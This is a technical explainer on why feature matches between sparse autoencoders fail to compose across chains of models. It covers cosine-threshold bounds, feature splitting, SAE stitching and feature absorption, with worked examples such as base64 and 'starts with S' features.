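# Feature splitting and many-to-one matches as causes of transitivity failure

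## What it means for feature matches to compose

Feature matching is the task of deciding which learned units of one neural network correspond to which learned units of another. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Researchers match features to compare models, to follow one model through its training, or to check whether two runs of the same analysis found the same units. Most methods match two models at a time. Across three or more models, matching is transitive if, whenever unit a in one model matches b in a second and b matches c in a third, a also matches c. Matching is often not transitive, partly because units do not correspond one to one. One model may have a single unit where another has several narrower ones (feature splitting). A unit may also lose some of its cases to a narrower unit, or combine several concepts.

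### Features, dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Here, a feature is any learned unit to be matched. The simplest candidate is a neuron, but neurons make poor units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts (properties of the input, such as "this is a percent sign"). The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Activations are the vectors of numbers that the larger network computes at some layer while it processes an input.

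An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, the encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b_{dec}.$$

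The function $\sigma$ leaves most of the strengths at zero. The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, which the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda S(f(x))$. The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages many features from being active at once, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Some variants, called TopK, keep only the $k$ largest strengths. The SAE therefore writes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

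The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) make up its dictionary, and the experimenter chooses how many it has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) worked with eight SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling the features doesn't change the function the SAE computes. So feature 512 of one SAE has no particular relation to feature 512 of another, and comparing the two SAEs requires working out which features correspond.

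### Why anyone wants chains

The practical reason to match features is to save work. It takes a person or a language model some effort to find out what each feature responds to, and there are tens of thousands of features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper, that reliable matches would let researchers carry interpretations from one SAE to the next and refine them, instead of starting again with every training run.

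Matching every pair directly takes a lot of compute when there are many SAEs. A single one-to-one matching of two 65,536-feature dictionaries took Song and colleagues a few hours on a multi-core processor. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and needed 36 separate matchings. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96, which makes 4,560 pairs, whereas 95 matchings are enough to join them all in a chain. Rather than match every pair, they compared each SAE with a chosen anchor, using a rule that takes less compute.

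Some studies examine chains of matches directly. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven points in the training of two Pythia language models, matched features between each checkpoint and the next, and called an unbroken run of matches a lineage. Their claims about which features persist are therefore claims about chains. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, did something similar across the layers of one model. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a transformer that models disease trajectories, links strong matches across three SAE training runs into groups. Of the 18,802 features active often enough to count, 36.8% turned up in all three runs. A group built from links like these can include features a and c that nobody has found to match each other.

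### The matching rules

A matching method consists of a measure of how alike two features are and a rule that turns those measurements into matches.

The two usual measures of feature similarity are decoder cosine and activation correlation. Decoder cosine is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It requires only the SAEs' weights, but it is meaningful only when both dictionaries are in the same space, as when both SAEs are trained on the same layer of the same model. Activation correlation measures how closely the activations of two features rise and fall together, which requires running both models on the same inputs. It also works for neurons and for networks that don't share a space.

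The choice of measure matters because decoder similarity and co-activation can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that features of two perfectly accurate SAEs can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never be active together, or have a decoder cosine of 0 and always be active together in exact proportion. A good match by direction also doesn't guarantee that two features have the same effect on the model's output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features by direction between SAEs trained on the same layer of a vision model, removed a feature and, separately, its partner, and compared how the model's output changed. Removing the partner reproduced the feature's effect, within a fixed tolerance, for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting. The share fell to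 zero when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches do carry information. But a claim that two features match is always relative to a particular measure and matching rule.

As for the rules, three are in common use.

Under the best-partner rule, each feature's match is the feature on the other side that resembles it most. Gerasimov and colleagues measure resemblance with decoder cosine; *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) uses a rank correlation of activations to match features between SAEs trained independently at different checkpoints and layers. The rule permits many-to-one matches, since several features can have the same best partner. It also depends on direction, because the best partner of a may be b while the best partner of b is another feature.

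A threshold rule accepts every pair whose similarity reaches some cutoff. The usual cutoff for decoder cosine similarity is 0.7, but it isn't fixed. After exploratory analysis, Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for their GPT-2 SAEs and 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection. A threshold permits many-to-one and one-to-many matches, and leaves some features unmatched. Gerasimov and colleagues apply the 0.7 cutoff on top of the best-partner rule. This removes weak matches but still allows several features to share a partner.

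One-to-one assignment uses each feature at most once, so no two features can share a partner. Of all the pairings that obey this rule, it picks the one with the highest total similarity, and the standard method for finding it is the Hungarian algorithm. But when two dictionaries are the same size, every feature gets a partner, however poor the match. Paulo and Belrose show a feature for abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations that was paired, at a similarity of 0.10, with one for stray characters inside longer words. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) state formally that two features need not be much alike even when matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights give the same partner. They compared an SAE trained on 5 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, and only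 2% of the features met their strict standard for a match.

Researchers therefore add a cutoff to one-to-one assignments too. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder and decoder assignments agree and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. Stecher and colleagues keep an assigned pair only if its activation correlation is at least 0.5. The remaining matches are still one-to-one, but some features are left unmatched.

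For SAEs of equal size that differ only in random seed, it seems to make little difference whether each feature is matched to its best partner or by one-to-one assignment. Gerasimov and colleagues tried both and got sets of matched features that overlapped by 0.978 out of 1, and Paulo and Belrose likewise found the share of matched features essentially unchanged. These results are weaker evidence for dictionaries of different sizes, where an assignment has to leave some features out.

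### Composition, transitivity and two kinds of error

Write $R$ for the set of matched pairs between dictionaries A and B, and $S$ for the set between B and C. Composing them means following one and then the other:

$$R \text{ then } S = \{(a,c) : \text{some } b \text{ has } (a,b)\in R \text{ and } (b,c)\in S\}.$$

Each pair in this set is a composed match. Comparing A with C directly, under the same rule, gives a set of direct matches, $T$. The matching is transitive on these three dictionaries when the two sets are equal. One-to-one assignments always compose into another one-to-one assignment, but it may differ from the direct one.

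Composed and direct matches can disagree in two ways. An extra pair occurs when the chain leads from a to c, but a and c do not match when compared directly. A missed pair is a direct match that no chain reaches, for instance because the SAE in the middle never learned the concept that a and c both respond to. Extra pairs can put a label on the wrong feature when someone carries it along the chain. Missed pairs make features look less persistent than they are, so a study of lineages could record a feature as dying when only a link in the chain is missing.

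Under the best-partner rule, or a one-to-one assignment between dictionaries of equal size, there are as many extra pairs as missed ones, because every a has exactly one composed and one direct partner, and each disagreement produces one error of each kind. With a cutoff, the two counts can differ. Raising the cutoff for the links but not for the direct comparison reduces extra pairs and increases missed ones, which a single figure for "agreement" can hide. The direct match used as the standard may also be wrong. In a forced assignment between poor candidates, the composed partner could easily be as good as the direct one.

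Cycle consistency, a closely related property, holds when following the matches around a closed loop, say from A to B to C and back to A, returns every feature to itself. For one-to-one assignments between dictionaries of equal size, where the match from C to A is the reverse of the match from A to C, cycle consistency around a triangle is the same condition as transitivity. The two conditions differ for best partners. Suppose $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have $b$ as their best partner, and the best partner of $b$ is $a_1$. Following the matches from $a_2$ to B and back then leads to $a_1$, so cycle consistency fails with only two dictionaries.

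Balagansky and colleagues matched features from layers 10, 12 and 20 of the language model Gemma 2 to each later layer in two ways, directly and by composing the layer-by-layer assignments. They then had a language model grade how similar the written descriptions of the matched features were. Composed matches did adequately for nearby layers and then diverged, while direct matches held up better. This is useful evidence that composed matches get worse as the chain gets longer. But the grades measure how alike the descriptions are, not how often the two methods pick the same partner, so the rate of either kind of error can't be estimated from them. Paulo and Belrose also learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, which Balagansky and colleagues used, started from the same random seed, and they think the good matches probably depend on that.

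### Why similarity thresholds do not chain

Even if no feature ever split and every dictionary had exactly one feature per concept, matches defined by a cosine threshold could still fail to compose. For example, three decoder directions could lie in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so at the usual cutoff of 0.7 the first matches the second and the second matches the third. The first and third have a cosine of 0, so they do not match.

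Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the general bound. Cosine similarity does not obey the triangle inequality that ordinary distances obey, but the angle underneath it does: the angle from a to c is at most the angle from a to b plus the angle from b to c. In terms of cosines,

$$\cos(a,c) \;\ge\; \cos(a,b)\cos(b,c) - \sqrt{\bigl(1-\cos^2(a,b)\bigr)\bigl(1-\cos^2(b,c)\bigr)}.$$

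When both links have the same cosine $s$, the right-hand side is $2s^2-1$. At $s = 0.7$ this is $2(0.49)-1 = -0.02$, so two links that pass a 0.7 cutoff don't guarantee even a positive cosine from end to end. To guarantee an end-to-end cosine of 0.7, each link can span at most half the corresponding angle, about 22.8 degrees, which requires a cosine of at least about 0.922. At the looser cutoff of 0.4, the end-to-end cosine can be as low as −0.68, an angle of about 133 degrees.

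Changing the measure does not solve this problem. Suvorikova and colleagues show that decoder similarity, activation similarity and causal similarity (how alike the changes in the model's output are when each feature is removed) are all cosines in different spaces, so the same bound applies to each. Ignoring the sign of a correlation doesn't help either. *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance* (2022) proves that the resulting distance between a and c can approach twice the sum of the distances from a to b and from b to c. Li's removal test can also pass both links in a chain but fail the end pair. It passes a pair when the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first. If three effects point the same way and have sizes 1, 1.5 and 2.25, each neighbouring pair just passes, but the first and last differ by 1.25 times the size of the first, so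 that pair fails.

These are worst cases. To see how a typical chain behaves, we can split the directions a and c each into a part along b and a leftover part perpendicular to b. With both links at exactly 0.7, the end-to-end cosine is $0.49 + 0.51\,u$, where $u$ is the cosine between the two leftovers. The pair passes direct comparison only if $u$ is at least about 0.41. Whether it does depends on why the features differ, and of two idealised cases, the pair passes in one and fails in the other.

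In the first case, a, b and c are noisy copies of a single underlying direction, each with its own independent noise. In a high-dimensional space all three cosines are then about equal, so if two of them are 0.7, the third is too, and chains of matches hold. In the second case, the direction drifts, with a new random change added at each step. The leftovers are then unrelated, so $u$ is near 0 and the cosines multiply. With links of 0.7, the cosine falls to 0.49 after two links and 0.34 after three. SAEs that differ only in their seed look more like the first case, and successive checkpoints or layers look more like the second, though real features need not follow either. The figures below are calculated from these formulas, not measured.

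| Links in the chain | Lowest possible end-to-end cosine, all links at 0.7 | End-to-end cosine under independent drift | Cosine each link needs to guarantee 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 0.922 |
| 3 | −0.73 | 0.34 | 0.965 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.980 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.991 |

The longest chains that Stecher and colleagues could build had six links, and their cutoff of 0.5 per link is looser than the one in the table. The bound alone doesn't limit how much the first and last features of such a chain can differ. For the features with the longest lineages, they also compared early checkpoints directly with the final one. Activation patterns at step 1,000 of training already correlated highly with those at step 143,000, but the cosine between the features' initial and final decoder directions was close to that of random vectors. These composed matches therefore pass a direct comparison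 of activations, but many would fail one of decoder directions. Because the researchers chose these features for their persistence, they are a poor guide to how ordinary chains fare.

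## How feature splitting breaks composition

Dictionaries of different sizes often divide the same concept differently, which can break a chain of matches even when no directions drift. Drift is a separate cause, and it can break a chain even when each concept has exactly one feature in every dictionary.

The standard example comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several sizes on the activations of a one-layer language model. In the dictionary of 512 features, a single feature fired on all text in base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one of 16,384 had many more. This is called feature splitting. The broad feature is the parent, and the narrower ones are its children.

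One of the three children fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text in ASCII, a standard character code. The researchers recognized this pattern only after noticing that the feature responds strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. Together the three seemed to cover the same tokens as the parent.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, give a formal definition in terms of the sets of inputs on which features fire. A parent with set $P$ splits into children with sets $C_1, \dots, C_k$ when

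$$P \approx C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_k, \qquad C_i \cap C_j \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } i \ne j.$$

Real splits are messier than this. A letter in a base64 string that encodes ASCII text seems to belong to two of the three categories. Bricken and colleagues also traced features for mathematical and scientific prose across their dictionaries and found that some merged as others split, so the features did not form a strict tree. The worked examples below use the clean definition.

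### Why larger dictionaries split features

The pressure for sparsity partly explains feature splitting. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) shows this with a toy model of two yes-or-no concepts, A and B, which are present on fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of inputs and occur together on a fraction $p_{AB}$. A dictionary with one feature per concept has an average of $p_A + p_B$ active features per input. A dictionary with three mutually exclusive features (A alone, B alone, both together) reconstructs the inputs equally well with an average of $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$. The split dictionary is therefore sparser if the concepts ever occur together.

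The same arithmetic applies to a parent feature and its child. Let A be "base64" and B be "digit in base64". B never occurs without A, so $p_{AB} = p_B$ and the saving is $p_B$. For example, if 10% of tokens were base64 and 3% were digits in base64, the average number of active features per token would fall from 0.13 to 0.10. This leaves one feature for digits in base64 and one for everything else in base64.

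Ayonrinde and colleagues propose judging dictionaries by how many bits it takes to transmit their activations, which discourages splitting when two concepts are only weakly correlated. This measure doesn't help with nested concepts. If we set $p_{AB} = p_B$ in their formula, the split still takes fewer bits whenever the parent is active on at most half of the inputs.

A penalty on the total size of the activations has a similar effect. Suppose the activation vector for a digit has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the parent's direction. The parent alone leaves a squared error of 0.36. Adding a feature for the "digit" detail, at right angles to the parent, removes the error but raises the total activity to 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. A child that points along the vector removes the error with an activity of 1. Three children also take up less of the dictionary than a parent and three detail features.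 A small dictionary keeps the parent only because it has too few features for all the children, and one broad feature that roughly fits every case is better than one precise feature that misses the other cases.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves the stronger result that a parent and its child cannot both appear in an optimal dictionary when training penalises total activity. The proof relies on a condition that any two features must meet. For a parent and a child, the condition uses the child's activity, with its mean subtracted and the result rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. The negative of the cosine between the two directions must lie in the range that this rescaled activity covers while the parent is off. Independent sparse features meet the condition easily, because each varies freely while the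 other is off. But a "labrador" feature never fires while the "dog" feature is off, so its rescaled activity is always −1 in those cases. The only cosine allowed is therefore 1, which would make the two features identical. Mutually exclusive children meet the condition at any angle as long as each is off at least half the time.

Dorrell shows that, under this theory, features can keep splitting as the dictionary widens until each ray of data (the points that lie in one direction from a central point) has its own feature. Dorrell also tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations in 14 million pairs of features. Violations did appear, mostly between nested features, when Dorrell ran the same SAE on code or on French and German Wikipedia, which are unlike its training text.

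Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, a large enough dictionary with suitable sparsity recovers parents and children together. Parents that disappear at medium sizes should therefore come back at larger ones. They tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the 512-feature dictionary for Google's Gemini embedding model, one feature for words starting with "a" fired on at least 88% of the words in each of the "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as" groups. At 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in the other groups, which now had their own features. At 131,072 features, there was again a feature for initial "a"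 that fired on most words in every group (at least 93%), alongside separate features for the two-letter beginnings.

The two theories probably disagree because they assume different training objectives. Dorrell's objective penalises all activity, so a parent that fires alongside its child always adds to the penalty. In a TopK SAE, the parent adds no penalty as long as the number of active features stays within $k$. Peng and colleagues found that the dip at medium sizes vanished when they raised $k$ in the smaller dictionaries to the value used in the largest ones. Some splitting therefore results from setting $k$ too low rather than from dictionary size itself.

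Splitting doesn't affect every feature. At a decoder cosine cutoff of 0.7, about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a partner in every larger one. This doesn't show that 70% stayed whole, because a feature that split still counts as having a partner if at least one of its children is above the cutoff. Peng and colleagues compared each pair of sizes directly, so they did not test chains of matches.

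### The base64 feature along two routes

How splitting affects a chain of matches depends on whether the middle dictionary is finer or coarser than the ones at the ends. The figures here come from worked examples, not measurements. Suppose every small dictionary has one base64 feature, and every large dictionary has the same three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

In a chain from a small dictionary to a large one and then to another small one, if a threshold rule links the parent to all three children, every path ends at the parent in the second small dictionary. The composed relation is therefore a single correct pair. The best-partner rule produces the same pair through one child. A label taken from the large dictionary can still mislead a reader, since "digits in base64" is too narrow for the feature at the end of the chain.

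One-to-one assignment is less safe on this route because it can pair each parent with only one child. If it pairs the starting parent with letters and the final parent with digits, the chain either stops at letters or continues to whatever other feature the assignment paired with letters. This may not happen often, because the two parents point in nearly the same direction and so tend to have the same nearest child.

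When the small dictionary is in the middle, letters, digits and ASCII in the first large dictionary all match its single parent, which matches all three children in the other large dictionary. The full relation contains nine pairs, of which only three are correct. The other rules give fewer pairs but do not identify the children any better.

| Rule for the links | Composed pairs | Correct | Extra | Missed | Correct with $k$ children |
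|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 9 | 3 | 6 | 0 | $k$ of $k^2$ |
| Best partner | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 of $k$ |
| One-to-one assignment | 1 | 1/3 on average | 2/3 on average | 2 2/3 on average | $1/k$ of 1, on average |

Under the best-partner rule, all three children match to the parent, which then matches to a single child in the other large dictionary, so exactly one of the three pairs is correct. Under one-to-one assignment, one child from each large dictionary is matched to the parent, and the composed match is correct only if these two children correspond. If the $k$ children are equally good candidates and the two choices are independent, the probability of a correct match is $1/k$.

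Some candidates may be better matches than others. If most base64 tokens are letters, the parent may point mostly towards letters, and both assignments will tend to match it to that child. When child $j$ is chosen with probability $q_j$, the chance of agreement is $\sum_j q_j^2$. For probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.66. Letters account for 0.64 of that, so digits and ASCII hardly ever get a composed match.

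A better rule for composing the same links would not fix this, because once letters and digits have both led to the parent, its onward links don't show which of them the path started from. Under the best-partner rule, a chain between two dictionaries of 98,304 features that passes through a dictionary of 768 can reach at most 768 features in the last dictionary, less than 1% of them.

The example also assumes that both large dictionaries split base64 in the same way. Peng and colleagues retrained three of their Gemini dictionaries with a new random seed, and matched 92% of directions between seeds at 512 features, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. If two large dictionaries split a concept differently, some child features in one have no correct match in the other, regardless of which intermediate dictionary is used.

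### The geometry of a split

For decoder directions, we can work out when a parent will link children that don't match each other. Let the parent's direction be a unit vector $p$, and let each child have cosine $c$ with it:

$$b_i = c\,p + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the remainder, a unit vector at right angles to $p$ that holds whatever is specific to that child. If the remainders of different children are also at right angles to each other, only the shared part contributes to the cosine between siblings:

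$$b_i \cdot b_j = c^2 \quad (i \ne j).$$

At the usual cutoff of 0.7, every child matches the parent if $c \ge 0.7$, and no two siblings match if $c^2 < 0.7$, which means $c < 0.837$. When $c$ is between these values, matching through the parent links all the siblings, while direct comparison links none. If each child also has a near-copy in the other large dictionary, direct comparison finds the three correct pairs, and the chain adds six wrong ones. At a cutoff of 0.4, the range for $c$ is 0.40 to 0.632.

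Outside that range, chains fail in other ways. If $c$ is above 0.837, siblings also match each other directly. Composed and direct matches then agree on all nine pairs, so the matching is perfectly transitive but still doesn't separate letters from digits. If $c$ is below 0.7, no child matches the parent, and the chain misses all three correct pairs.

Remainders at right angles are a convenient assumption, and probably a generous one. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, describe a weekday feature in a 768-feature dictionary that had split into features for single days in one of 49,152. The weekday direction seemed close to the mean of the day directions. If a parent is exactly the mean of $k$ equally similar children, their remainders must cancel out, so they point partly away from each other and siblings are less alike:

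$$b_i \cdot b_j = c^2 - \frac{1-c^2}{k-1}.$$

The upper end of the range rises from 0.837 to $\sqrt{0.7 + 0.3/k}$, which is 0.894 for three children and 0.862 for seven, so wrong links through the parent are possible over a wider range of angles.

Splitting can also break transitivity when each dictionary in the chain is larger than the last. Suppose a weekday feature splits into features for groups of days, which then split into features for single days. If the cosine is 0.8 at each step and the two changes in direction are orthogonal, both links pass the match threshold, but the end-to-end cosine is 0.64 and the direct comparison fails. The composed match between the weekday feature and a Monday feature is an error if a match means that they are the same feature, but not if it means that one is a more specific version of the other.

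Activation correlation gives a different picture. Treat the features as simply on or off, with a parent that is active on a fraction $P$ of inputs and $k$ equally common children that never overlap. The correlation between the parent and any child is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{k-P}},$$

or about $1/\sqrt{k}$ for a rare parent. The correlation between siblings is slightly below zero. At the cutoff of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues used, a rare parent matches each of two or three equal children (0.71 and 0.58) but none of four. A split into many parts therefore tends to end a chain that relies on activations, while one that relies on decoder directions may continue to the wrong sibling.

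Measured splits can fall well outside the range where the parent causes extra pairs. In the 2,048-feature dictionary of Peng and colleagues, the direction of the "ab" feature was roughly 0.85 times the largest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. Prefix directions are nearly at right angles in the largest dictionary, so the child's cosine with the "a" direction is only about 0.4. The formula $c^2$ then predicts a sibling cosine near 0.15. Peng and colleagues did not report the sibling cosine for that dictionary, but the median cosine between prefix directions in their 32,768-feature dictionary was 0.144. With a cutoff of 0.7, a chain through such a parent would miss the children rather than confuse them with each other.

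### What SAE stitching found

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out how much of a larger dictionary consists of finer versions of features already in a smaller one. The method moves features from one SAE into another and measures the effect on reconstruction. The features need no conversion because the SAEs share a layer.

They trained all eight GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the average number of active features per token rose only from 35 to 44, while the mean squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. For comparison, they also used two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

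The basic test adds one feature from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the feature duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers classified each feature in the larger SAE by its highest decoder cosine similarity with any feature in the smaller one. Features below the cutoff are "novel latents", and features above it are "reconstruction latents". The cutoff for GPT-2 is 0.7, roughly where adding a feature goes from mostly reducing the error to mostly increasing it. In Gemma Scope, that change came at about 0.4.

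For the step from 768 to 1,536 features, Bussmann and Leask report the following counts.

| Features in the larger dictionary | Number | Adding one lowers the error | Adding one raises the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 novel features cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, so the larger dictionary was not just a finer version of the smaller one but included concepts it had missed. Many-to-one matches are also unavoidable here, because all 879 reconstruction features in the table have a close counterpart among only 768 features. At least 111 of them must share a counterpart with another feature. Between dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features were reconstruction latents, compared with 57% for this step, so the change in size accounts for most of the difference.

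The cutoff is much better at identifying novel features than reconstruction features. Almost every novel feature lowered the error, but so did 281 of the reconstruction features, nearly a third. Some of these may be child features that carry detail their parent lacked. If so, a pair of features can pass the cutoff without being interchangeable.

Reconstruction features can't simply be added, so the researchers swapped them in. They linked a small-dictionary feature to a large-dictionary feature whenever their cosine similarity exceeded the cutoff, then grouped the features that were connected by links. In each group, they replaced the small-dictionary features with the large-dictionary ones. By adding the novel features and then swapping the groups, they moved from 768 features to 12,288 in steps, with a working SAE at each one. Swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, as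 the theory of splitting predicts, though most individual swaps made reconstruction somewhat worse.

This is good evidence that groups of features can correspond when individual features do not, so connected groups are a natural unit for composing matches. In some groups, though, a large-dictionary feature was close to several small-dictionary features rather than to a single parent, which suggests that it is a combination of features. Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs, called meta-SAEs, on the decoder directions to take such features apart.

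### Features with no counterpart

A feature that the middle dictionary never learned breaks a chain differently from one that has split. The 1,536-feature dictionary has a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the 768-feature dictionary has no useful parent for it. The closest feature in the smaller dictionary, at a cosine of 0.35, responds to words like "suggest" and "note". The next closest, at about 0.30, respond to words like "surely" and "protect".

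The reconstruction errors support this. When the "make sure" feature is active, the larger SAE's error is 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller SAE's is 0.59 higher, so the information is missing from the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues saw the same pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel features.

Suppose two large dictionaries both have a "make sure" feature, and the chain between them passes through the 768-feature dictionary, which has no matching feature. The chain should end there. With a cutoff it does, and the chain misses the pair. Without one, the forced match is the feature for "suggest" and "note", and the chain continues from there to a similar feature in the other large dictionary. Anyone who carries labels along the chain would then attach "make sure" to an unrelated feature.

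O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied such a rule to SAEs for embeddings of scientific abstracts, matching every feature of a larger dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a smaller one, with no cutoff. Some pairs were near-copies, and in others the larger dictionary's feature covered a narrower topic within its neighbour's. In a few pairs, the two features shared hardly any meaning or activity. These forced matches do no harm when the pairs are inspected, as they were in this study, but they would if matches were chained automatically.

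When a chain passes through the parent of a split feature, keeping all the candidates on the other side preserves the correct child. But if the middle dictionary lacks the concept, there is no reason to expect the correct feature to be among the candidates, and only a direct comparison or a different middle dictionary can find it.

You can't tell from a low cosine which of these has happened. The "ab" feature in the 2,048-feature dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.4 with the direction for initial "a", so a cutoff of 0.7 would class it as novel even though it split off from a broader feature. Adding it to the smaller SAE might well lower the error too, because most of its direction is new. A better check is whether the candidate parent fires on nearly all the inputs where the child fires. If it does, the child probably split off from it. The "make sure" feature should fail that check,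 since its nearest neighbours respond to other words.

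## How feature absorption breaks composition

In a clean split, narrower features replace the broad one and together cover all its cases. Sometimes the broad feature survives but stops firing on some of its cases, because a narrower feature now represents its direction there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "feature absorption" for this. Absorption is hard to spot from the broad feature's top-firing examples, because they all still fit the concept. Two dictionaries can therefore each have a convincing "starts with S" feature, but these features may fire on different S words.

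Their main example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 3 of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Feature 6510 fires on most words that begin with S. As a classifier for that concept, it has an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no missed cases. But it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fires instead.

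Feature 1085 still contains the information about the first letter. To locate it, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction in activation space for "starts with S". The decoder direction of feature 1085 has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

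They then set feature 1085 to zero on "short". The model's score for the answer "S", relative to its average score for the other letters, fell by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 before repeating the test, the effect disappeared. So on this word the model was getting the letter S from the "short" feature.

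Another SAE in the same collection has a harmless split, with one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Both are easy to find and describe. By contrast, no one reading the description "starts with S" would expect an exception for "short".

### Why training favours absorption

The argument of Chanin and colleagues needs only two concepts. Let $p$ be the direction of the parent concept ("starts with S") and $s$ the direction of the specific one ("short"), both of length 1 and at right angles. The specific concept never occurs without the parent, so an input contains neither concept, the parent alone ($p$), or both ($p+s$). Now take a family of two-feature SAEs, indexed by a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

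$$e_1 = p - \delta s,\quad e_2 = s,\qquad d_1 = p,\quad d_2 = s + \delta p.$$

Each feature's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector ($e_1$ or $e_2$) with the input, or zero if that is negative. The decoder directions are $d_1$ and $d_2$. At $\delta = 0$, each concept has one clean feature.

When the input is $p$, the first feature fires at strength 1, the second stays silent, and the reconstruction is $p$. When the input is $p+s$, the first fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, which gives

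$$(1-\delta)\,p + (s + \delta p) = p + s.$$

The reconstruction is therefore perfect whatever $\delta$ is, and only the sparsity penalty changes. If the parent occurs alone with probability $P_p$ and both concepts occur together with probability $P_{ps}$, the average total activity is

$$P_p + (2-\delta)\,P_{ps}.$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. At $\delta = 1$, the parent feature does not activate when the specific concept is present, and the other feature's direction is the sum of the parent direction and the specific concept's direction.

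One weakness is that $d_2$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows, and a longer decoder vector allows weaker activations with no penalty. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Suvorikova and colleagues repeat the comparison under that restriction and find that absorption still reduces total activity. With two equally strong concepts, the total on joint inputs falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, rather than to 1. The total, $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, decreases steadily from $\delta=0$ to $\delta=1$, so increasing absorption never raises it along the way.

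In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, that the proof compares members of one hand-built family and so doesn't show that the best possible SAE absorbs. Dorrell's result on optimal dictionaries partly fills this gap. It rules out a parent and child pair but allows two features that never fire together, and full absorption turns the first into the second.

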